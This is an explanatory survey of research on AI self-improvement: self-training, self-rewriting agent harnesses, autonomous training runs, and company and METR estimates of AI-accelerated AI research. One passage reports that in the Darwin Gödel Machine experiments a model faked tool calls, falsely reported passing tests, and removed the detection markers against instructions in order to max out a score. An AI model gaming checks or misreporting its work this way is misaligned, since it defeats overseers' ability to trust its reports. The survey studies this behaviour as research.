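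In Lin's explanation, training first strengthens useful habits the model already has, then narrows it around a few brittle patterns that happened to earn rewards. A pass/fail reward also does little to help a model recover once it has gone wrong, because when every attempt fails, there is no success to reinforce. That might be why restarting from update 150 of the long run left the model at 0% after 20 more updates, while restarting from update 50 took it to 81%.

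Training with a correct reward doesn't always end in collapse. *RLPF* (2026) trained a model to write programs that are both correct and fast, and the model's reward peaked around update 1,552 and then declined only mildly. Shafayat and colleagues' run with true answers didn't collapse at all. Lin's result shows that besides a correct signal, developers need to notice the peak and keep the model from that point. AlphaEvolve similarly stores its best programs, but a developer has to test every saved model to find the best one.

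### Models that write their own questions

A model eventually has little left to learn from a fixed set of questions, so some researchers have tried having it write new ones. In Absolute Zero, a 2025 system, a model sets itself programming tasks and learns from the results of running the code. R-Zero, from the same year, has no such outside check. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes the model as generating both the questions and the answers. One copy writes questions, another answers each one repeatedly, and the majority answer becomes the label.

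According to He and colleagues, R-Zero rewards the question writer most when the solver's confidence is near 50%, which keeps the questions challenging as the solver improves. But the vote among the solver's attempts is more likely to be wrong on these questions than on ones where nearly all attempts agree. Absolute Zero avoids this problem because Python gives the same result however hard the task is, but this limits it to tasks that code can check.

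Related systems differ widely in how soon they stop improving. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the idea to models that answer questions by searching for information. Its solvers peaked within about 50 updates, and rounds after the second brought little or no improvement. In *MM-Zero* (2026), which works with images, a model with 8 billion weights was still improving in the fifth and last round.

*RemoteZero* (2026) offers some evidence about the cause of such plateaus. The system learns to find places in satellite images without human labels. With a fixed set of queries, its gains had nearly stopped by the sixth round. When the researchers doubled the accumulated queries for each new version, accuracy kept rising. A shortage of new queries seems to have caused much of that plateau. But the new queries came from an existing dataset, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could have written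 equally useful ones itself.

### Whether training adds ability or reliability

Even steady gains leave open whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. Researchers often study this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

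pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two equal groups of problems. Before training, a model solves the first group on 50% of attempts and the second on 2%. Training raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to zero, so average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 26% to 45%. With 100 attempts per problem, however, the original model would solve nearly all of the first group and 87% of the second, or 93% overall, while the trained model would solve only 50%.

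In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues reported that models trained with checkable rewards did better than the originals when each had one attempt at a problem, but the originals caught up and often overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds of attempts. The researchers concluded that this training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied that the training had been too short and too narrow. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 updates on a wide range of tasks, and it solved some problems that the original had failed on every attempt.

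Neither result settles the question, partly because pass@k is hard to interpret at large *k*. A success may be a lucky guess, especially on multiple-choice questions, and a failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem will almost certainly fail in 256 attempts. Training that raised this chance to one in two would, strictly speaking, only make an existing ability more reliable, but to anyone using the model the ability would be new.

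Pass@k indicates how many problems the model can still solve at least once in k attempts, and therefore learn from. Later rounds will run out of new successes if training only makes the model solve those problems more often, but each round can give the next one more to train on if the model also learns to solve new problems.

Recent results are mixed. Wilson and colleagues gave their models 64 attempts at each of 134 hard maths problems after ten updates. The pass rate was 85.5% after training with true answers and 86.2% after training with the models' own votes. Correct labels therefore did not help the models solve more problems than votes did, though ten updates is a very short run. By contrast, the two rounds of checker-based training in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* let a model solve more problems within a fixed number of attempts, although the original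 model might have caught up with more attempts.

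## Agents that rewrite their own instructions, tools and code

An improvement can also last without training if it is made in the agent's harness. In their survey, Chen and colleagues call this the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself, because a harness is text and code that both people and agents can read and edit.

A coding agent might start with an editing tool that can only overwrite whole files. After the agent fails some tasks on a benchmark, a model reads the logs of those failures and suggests a tool that replaces one passage at a time. The agent adds the new tool to its own code, and the system runs the changed version on the benchmark to decide whether to keep it. The next change can then build on that version. The model's weights stay the same throughout.

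The benchmark measures whether the agent got better at its tasks. Recursive self-improvement also requires the agent to get better at improving itself, which is much harder to test.

### From proofs to benchmark scores

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility, a measure of how well it can expect to achieve its goals. Expected utility covers everything the program will do afterwards, so the proof would also account for the rewrite's effect on later rewrites. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits Schmidhuber with the first concept of a fully self-referential problem solver, but says no version was feasible until language-model agents became powerful enough.

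These agents adopt rewrites without proving that they help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such proofs are impossible in practice, so its system tries each change and measures the result. For example, a tool for running tests may look certain to help a coding agent but confuse it in a project with a different test setup.

A measurement is much weaker than a proof. An agent with a true success rate of 50% will score below 44% or above 56% on a sample of 60 tasks about a third of the time. The score also doesn't directly measure the agent's later rewrites.

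### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The main experiment started with a simple agent that was built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and could run commands and overwrite files. Agents were tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from software projects. The system made 80 new versions, one at a time or in pairs. For each one, OpenAI's o1 read the log of a failed task and suggested one general improvement. The parent agent made the change to its own code. Because o1 had access to the benchmark's private tests, its suggestions might have led to hard-coded answers, but Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and changes by hand and found none.

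Every version that could still edit code went into an archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. The system drew parents from the archive at random, with each agent's chance proportional to

1/(1 + *e*^(−10(*s* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

where *s* is its score and *n* is the number of its working children. An agent that scores 50% and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.050. One that scores 20% and has none gets 0.047, so the system is almost as likely to try the weaker agent. This gave unpromising versions a chance to lead somewhere, and the final agent's ancestors included two that had scored worse than their own parents.

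The table shows the best scores with parts of the system removed. Polyglot is a benchmark of programming tasks in several languages. The agents used OpenAI's o3-mini on this benchmark.

| System | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
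| No archive, always modifies the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered most. Without it, one bad change could weaken the agent that had to make all the later ones.

The Polyglot scores in the table come from a sample of 50 tasks. On the full benchmark, the starting agent scored 14.2%, about the same as on the sample, but the best agent's score fell to 30.7%. The best agent was chosen for its high score on a small sample, so that score was probably partly luck. The gain is still large, and on SWE-bench the final agent came close to the best open-source agent built by people and checked by the benchmark's maintainers, which scored 51% on the same tasks.

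Several of the changes resemble methods from earlier sections. The agent learned to make multiple attempts and have a model choose among them, to use its previous attempts when writing new ones, and to try again when it had changed only the test files. It also gained more precise tools for viewing and editing files.

The harness developed on SWE-bench transferred to another model better than the one developed on Polyglot. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the SWE-bench harness raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%, while the Polyglot harness raised the Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

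The system also gamed a score. Claude sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result without running the tool, and in one case reported that tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this. The harness recorded special markers whenever an agent used a tool, so their checker treated a marker in the model's own text as a sign of an imitated tool call. One version reached the maximum score of 2.0 after two modifications by removing the markers, although it had been instructed to leave them alone. Another made real progress and scored 1.67. The agents could not see the checking code in this experiment, and gaming was more frequent when they could.

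### Better at tasks or better at improving

Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself, because changing its harness is a coding task. They tested this by comparing the full system, in which improved agents changed themselves, with a version in which the starting agent made every change. The best score on SWE-bench was 50% with the full system and 39% with the other version. About 41 of the full system's 80 new agents could still edit code, compared with 26 in the other version.

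This is real evidence for the second claim, but it has weaknesses. The full run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while the run with a fixed modifier cost about $10,000, and spending more on the latter might have narrowed the gap. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full system's run three times on Polyglot, with similar results, but reported no repeat runs for SWE-bench. The version without an archive also modified itself, yet it too produced only 26 working agents. o1 proposed all the changes, so the agents could get better at carrying out improvements but not at thinking of them.

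Later work also casts doubt on the assumption that an agent that codes well will also be good at improving itself. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) reports that an agent's own success rate poorly predicts how well its descendants will do. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places next in this line of work, chooses parents by the combined results of each agent and its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 45% of its tasks, but A and its descendants together solve 30%, while agent B solves 35%, but B and its descendants together solve 42%. The Darwin Gödel Machine would tend to favour A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B.

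The family's success rate is more directly relevant to the second claim because it reflects what an agent's changes lead to. But it still measures task performance, and estimating it requires many tests of many descendants.

HyperAgents, another successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, also lets agents edit the procedure for modifying agents, and applies the method to tasks other than coding. In the original system, o1 looked for improvements using a fixed prompt, and people had fixed the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents.

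### Letting the evaluator change

All of these systems evaluate their agents by a fixed standard. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the standard improve during the search. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors are evolving too.

The search runs in stages, each with one fixed evaluator, such as a model that reviews code or papers. During each stage, the system also develops candidate evaluators and tests them on examples with known answers, such as papers that people accepted or rejected. At the end of the stage, a candidate replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on those examples. If one does, the system discards every score that depended on the old evaluator, since scores from different evaluators aren't comparable.

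This keeps the evaluator from simply becoming more generous, as the self-grading model in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* did. It also means that the process has a fixed reference after all, because the examples with known answers stay the same. (The researchers sometimes added a second test, described below.)

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort solved 68.8% of the test tasks with a standard harness. A search with a fixed evaluator produced a harness that raised this to 75.0%, and the Red Queen search produced one that reached 82.1%. Those two scores, and the others reported for the evolved harnesses, all match whole numbers of tasks out of 28. If the test set had 28 tasks, the Red Queen harness solved two more than the fixed-evaluator harness. On Polyglot, the Red Queen harness scored 71.7% and the fixed-evaluator harness 69.9%.

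The approach should matter more where no automatic test exists. In one experiment, agents wrote scientific papers that were judged by four model reviewers and no humans. With the same search budget, the average acceptance rate was 21.8% for the fixed-evaluator search and 38.8% for the Red Queen search. All four reviewers preferred the writer from the Red Queen search, but one accepted 2% of its papers and another accepted 81%.

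In proof writing, the best Red Queen agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed system. However, one of the three graders came from the same search as the agent. Without that grader, the agent averaged 4.03 and the human-designed system 4.08.

The reviewers did improve in one respect, their treatment of AI-written papers. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted these at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues collected AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and agreed with the known decisions 80% of the time, though the more lenient reviewer was more accurate overall.

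These results are relevant to the second claim because the evaluator, which improved, is part of the system that makes improvements. But Iacob and colleagues did not test whether the agent that edits the code got better at editing. A direct test would give the early and late agents the same starting code and budget, and compare the results.

### Skills written by people and by agents

Skills are a part of the harness that agents can easily write for themselves. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that an agent can open when a task seems to need it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks from fields such as finance, science and cybersecurity. Skills written by people raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, but the benefit depended on the rest of the harness. With these skills, Claude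 Opus 4.7 passed 61.2% of tasks in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, and 53.1% in the open-source OpenHands. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 60.8% in Google's harness and 52.8% in OpenHands. Without the skills, the gap between harnesses was only 0.9 points for Claude and 2.2 points for Gemini.

The study also had three of the combinations write skills before attempting each task. *SoK* (2026) reports that such skills lowered the pass rate by an average of 1.3 points in an early version of the benchmark. The losses were larger with the newer models in the current version.

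| Model and harness | Effect of human-written skills | Effect of self-written skills |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | +24.8 | −11.5 |

Sometimes the agents never found the skills they had written, and sometimes writing them took effort away from the task. Some skills contained wrong advice, written with confidence. The agents had to write their advice before finding out whether it worked, much like a model criticising its own answer without outside feedback.

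Agents do better when they can test a skill and revise it. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of whether improving the procedure for revising skills also helps. Its agent follows a "meta-skill", a set of instructions for improving other skills. The agent tries a skill on some tasks, looks for the causes of failures, and writes one or two new versions. An independent reviewer then rejects changes that have no substance or that the agent never uses.

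The same procedure can improve the meta-skill. The agent uses each version of the meta-skill to improve skills for a set of practice problems, and the version's score is the average gain from those skills. If one version raises a skill from 40% to 50% and another raises it to 55%, the second is better at improving skills, whatever its effect on the agent's own answers. The agent cannot edit the scoring.

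The agents used GPT-6 Luna and took 83 SkillsBench tasks. The table shows their pass rates.

| Source of the skills | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| SkillEvolver, an earlier system with a fixed procedure | 54.5% |
| Skill∞ with its original meta-skill | 55.9% |
| People | 56.4% |
| Skill∞ with its improved meta-skill | 60.7% |

Improving the meta-skill therefore added 4.8 points, about four tasks out of 83, and took the agent's skills from roughly the human level to somewhat above it. The gain is modest, but the agent can reuse the better meta-skill on any number of later tasks. Self-improvement made the agent a better improver, but the comparison covers only the first and last versions of the meta-skill, so it doesn't show whether a second round of the same length would add as much.

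### Recursa's stored knowledge

*Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) follows a system of the same name through several rounds. The system, which Alibaba researchers released in November 2026, stores instructions, skills and notes on past work in a knowledge repository. Its model and harness stay fixed, and the researchers leave changing them to future work.

The test used the files of an imaginary law firm, with more than 9,000 documents. In a typical task, the model must find the latest signed merger agreement that bars the seller from seeking other buyers. Before learning, the model searched for the term "no-shop" and missed the right agreement because its clause had a different heading. Afterwards, it also searched for "exclusivity" and "no solicitation", and found the agreement.

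Recursa first read the files and wrote 14 skills from them, which made its work cheaper but hardly more accurate. It then practised on 150 training tasks. Several copies of the same model each took a different group of tasks, diagnosed failures, edited the skills and checked that the edits didn't break anything that had worked. The system merged their edits and continued for four more rounds. The table shows the percentage of 100 separate test tasks on which another model judged that the answer met every requirement.

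| Model | Before learning | After reading | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 30 | 33 | 48 | 55 | 43 | 52 | 48 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 35 | 34 | 46 | 43 | 46 | 39 | 40 |

Zhu and colleagues' headline results are 55% and 46%, the highest test score in each row. Choosing the best round by its test score slightly overstates the gain. The averages over the five rounds, 49% and 43%, are fairer estimates and still show that the system improved at the tasks without help from a stronger model.

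Scores do not rise steadily after the first round or two. Recursa's learners also store reflections on how they learn, which should make later rounds more productive, but any such effect was too small to show up in 100 tasks, where chance alone can move a score by 5 points. In the earlier notation, the first gain *g* was large and the ratio *r* seems to have been close to zero. The learners may have improved while the remaining failures got harder, but Zhu and colleagues did not separate these effects by giving early and late learners the same fresh problems.

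### Running a model's training without a person

Agents can also rewrite the code and data used to train a model. After a model's initial training on large amounts of text, developers teach it skills such as reasoning and following instructions, a stage called post-training. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) had agents run the post-training of Nemotron, an open NVIDIA model with 30 billion weights, for several weeks without human intervention. The goal was a high score in a public NVIDIA contest based on logic puzzles.

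In each of four rounds, eight coding agents started from the same training code, which people had written and checked. One agent ran the code unchanged to measure how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each tried a different kind of change. Another agent then summarised the results, and a "meta agent" rewrote the search plan for the next round. The table shows the score on the system's internal test and on the contest's public leaderboard.

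| Round | Internal test | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry stood at 0.87 on 1 June 2026, and the agents' model was eighth of about 4,000.

In the third round, the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, where the model had been weakest. They raised its internal score on these puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. When they gave the puzzles less weight in training, the internal score fell but the leaderboard score did not. The meta agent concluded that the internal test had become misleading. For the fourth round, it asked for changes that might lower the internal score while raising the leaderboard score, and got the best result of the run.

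Shi and colleagues call this a discovery, and it changed the search procedure as well as the model. But the agents had a lot of help. After each round they could see the leaderboard, an outside signal, and the meta agent's permanent instructions already ranked the leaderboard above the internal test and told the agent to watch the gap between the two. A system with only its internal test would have seen its score jump to 0.93 and had no reason to doubt it. Because the leaderboard also guided the search, the final score may be slightly inflated, and it comes from a single run that nobody has repeated.

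Later systems have extended the approach to other models. *TrainExplorer* (2026) ran post-training on four small models and outperformed earlier autonomous systems on all of them. On one, Qwen3-1.7B, it came close to the official instruction-trained version's coding score of 68.9%.

A-Evolve-Training started each round from the original training code but kept adding to its search plan, which included a list of ideas not to try again. Shi and colleagues had first tried a team of specialised agents that built on one another's unfinished work, but unnoticed variations accumulated along with the intended changes, and it became impossible to tell what had helped. The Darwin Gödel Machine did badly for a similar reason when it always modified its latest version.

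Coding agents did the research in every round, and the improved Nemotron model took no part in it. A model that is better at logic puzzles is not necessarily better at designing training runs. For the improvement to be recursive, the newly trained model would have to replace those agents and do their job better.

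## What AI companies report about AI doing AI research

Anthropic and OpenAI use their new models, sometimes before public release, to help develop the next ones. Both companies have published figures on how much of this work their models do. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, also estimated how much faster Anthropic's progress had become. All of this evidence is observational. Researchers can't compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that develops its models without AI, so they have to rely on changes over time, and Anthropic's staff, budget and methods were changing too.

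### Anthropic's figures

The first five rows of the table come from *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026. The last row is an estimate the company released in September, and refers to work that Claude led under human supervision.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | How Anthropic obtained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 | Traced merged lines of code to Claude |
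| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much, second quarter of 2026 | Counted lines |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 | Had a Claude model judge staff's coding sessions |
| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times, April 2026 | Gave each new model the same test |
| Suggested a better next step than the researcher took | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 | Had a Claude model judge 129 moments from past sessions |
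| Research and development work led by Claude | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Used ratings from its own models |

In an October securities filing reported by Infobae, Anthropic put Claude's share of code at over 90% for September and said that engineers had contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The rise from 80% may be smaller than it seems, because Anthropic's leaders had already estimated 90% or more by counting scripts and experimental code, which the 80% figure excludes.

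In the speed test, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast, so 52 times is far beyond human performance on this task. But Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that real training runs would not speed up by as much.

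Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. A series of 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast and used up most of the room for improvement. METR started six AI models from code near the end of that series, with a budget of up to $10,000, and The Decoder reports that they made only small contributions. A leading company's main training code is probably closer to this heavily optimized code than to the code in Anthropic's test. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on Gemini's training time was similarly modest.

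The test of next steps comes closer to measuring research judgement. Anthropic found moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A separate Claude, given the session's outcome, then compared the two choices. These were all moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well. In those cases, the judge preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20% of the time. The two results resemble a fix rate and a break rate. A researcher who always deferred to Claude would avoid some detours but would also abandon many good ideas, and can't know in advance which kind of moment they face.

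Anthropic has also had agents run a whole project, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% meant matching the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents proposed and tested their own ideas, shared their findings, and reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents, like AlphaEvolve, had a score to work against.

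### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* focuses on how researchers use agents. By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Agents ran for a combined 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight-hour day a person worked. Before June, they ran for less time than people worked. This comparison measures only running time, so an agent that spends eight hours repeating a failed repair counts the same as one that spends eight hours finishing an experiment.

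In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. More use of agents went along with more experiments, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown considerably, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of research work, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI. In January, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents were doing more of every type of work, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the output.

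According to an automated classifier, agents' success rates generally rose between January and July on tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so the success rate for tasks of that length partly measures how well a person and an agent work together.

Based on this evidence, OpenAI says it has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It expects research as a whole to speed up by less than these measures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

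In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) reports a "strong expectation", based on internal results, that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. The essay doesn't include those results, so outsiders can't assess them. Pachocki also observes that current training methods improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure. If so, benchmark scores will tend to rise faster than some abilities that matter a great deal for building the next model, such as judging which research direction is worth pursuing.

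### Why more code does not mean equally faster research

Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half planning experiments and interpreting the results. If AI made the coding instantaneous but each experiment still needed as much thought, the researcher could run only twice as many experiments. An eightfold increase in code must therefore come partly from more code per experiment, work that nobody would otherwise have done, or AI's help with the thinking. As an example of extra work, Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years.

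Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. Others at METR disagree. One reader objected that making code easier to produce may let a team test more ideas without finding good ones more often.

If the figure in the October filing is comparable with the one from June, code per engineer rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next. But nothing else Anthropic or METR has published suggests that research sped up nearly that much in three months.

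Code also varies in quality. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes by recent AI agents that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now about as good as the company's human-written code, but Der Spiegel reports that developers still have to check it line by line because the model too often invents something that doesn't work.

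Asking staff how much AI helps them takes into account how valuable they think their work is, but it requires them to imagine doing the same work without AI. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people may spend the time they save on less valuable tasks.

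Such estimates warrant caution. In an earlier controlled trial, METR (2026) found that tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down, although the developers believed the tools had sped them up. Later tools probably do speed people up, but METR has struggled to measure by how much. In February, METR (2026) explained that its new trial had become unreliable because more developers were refusing to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those developers may well benefit most from AI, so their absence probably lowers the estimate. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

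In May 2026, METR criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report to support the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR thought the results provided little evidence either way because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

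Counting discoveries would avoid some of these problems because it measures results rather than activity. In a METR study published in August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models had increased the rate of discovery. But many of the important discoveries in AI development are trade secrets, so an outsider would need access to a company's internal information to count them.

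### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside study of how much AI is speeding up AI research at a leading company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, staff numbers and the use of AI.

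Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They compared the rate at which the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
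| AECI under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

An estimate of 1.9 means that Anthropic progressed almost twice as fast as it had before. The lower figure for all developers has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

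METR's judgement covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear answers. A model could improve twice as fast at these without improving twice as fast at choosing experiments. News reports tended to leave out this limit. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described Anthropic as developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

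The estimate also depends on a few recent models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that adding newer, unreleased Anthropic models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the scores also fit a large jump with the Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate.

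The difference matters for recursive self-improvement. A company that usually gains 15 points a year and gains 10 more from one unusually large model will gain 25 points that year and perhaps only 15 the next. Even in dprkay's version, progress was faster after the jump than before it, so a jump alone would not explain the data.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress had risen from 1 unit a year to 2, for example, it would have reached only about 1.2 without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Compute is the obvious alternative explanation, and Todd had pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue, which pays for compute, was growing about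 tenfold a year. METR's researchers think that factors other than AI played a larger part in late 2025.

Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that material had been redacted. METR says much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

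The missing material includes the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI and the analysis of possible bottlenecks, although METR did publish its conclusion that nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration over the next year. These two findings bear most directly on whether improvements are feeding back into further improvements.

The assessment is still the best evidence so far that such feedback exists at a leading company. If METR is right, Anthropic's models are helping to produce better models substantially faster than people would alone. But one year of scores can't distinguish a rate that doubles once and stays there from one that keeps rising. In the notation used earlier, METR has good evidence of a gain, *g*, but much less evidence about the ratio, *r*.

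Doubling the rate of progress probably requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity, because better models also depend on computing power for training and experiments. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates, with great uncertainty, that productivity would have to increase perhaps 10 times, which is close to the 12 times that some Anthropic staff have informally reported. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) The agreement is encouraging, but both numbers are too uncertain for either to confirm the other.

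### What the companies stand to gain

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its assessment. In a video for investors, which Willison (2026) transcribed, co-founder Tom Brown described the company's "compute multipliers", discoveries that let it train an equally good model with less computing power. A multiplier of 4, for example, means that a model needs only a quarter as much. Brown called these discoveries a competitive advantage and said that Claude would be able to find them entirely by itself. Anthropic therefore benefits if investors believe that its AI is already speeding up research.

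Anthropic has a reason to be cautious about announcing a large speed-up in a risk report, because its safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest rate of progress it sustained before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August, its public risk report estimated that AI had less than doubled the rate of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under 2 times, and although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the confidential version.

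In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic has since told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks the company already has.

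Companies can have an incentive to overstate or understate their figures, so discounting every figure by a fixed amount for exaggeration isn't enough. Selection may be the larger problem, because companies decide which measurements to publish. METR took no payment for its assessment, which helps, but it used free access to Anthropic's models and can repeat such work only if companies keep giving it access.

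### Where self-critique appears

Much of this work involves self-critique. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so the Claude-based reviewer mentioned earlier resembles a self-critique loop. However, the reviewer can read the code without seeing the reasoning behind it, and staff and tests provide further checks.

Agents also revise their work in response to outside signals. In the speed test, these signals come from a timer and correctness checks. In a less structured case, an upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days. At OpenAI, agents increasingly monitor training runs, and a drop in a score or an unexpected error can prompt a change.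 These are mostly the conditions in which experiments have found that revision works well.

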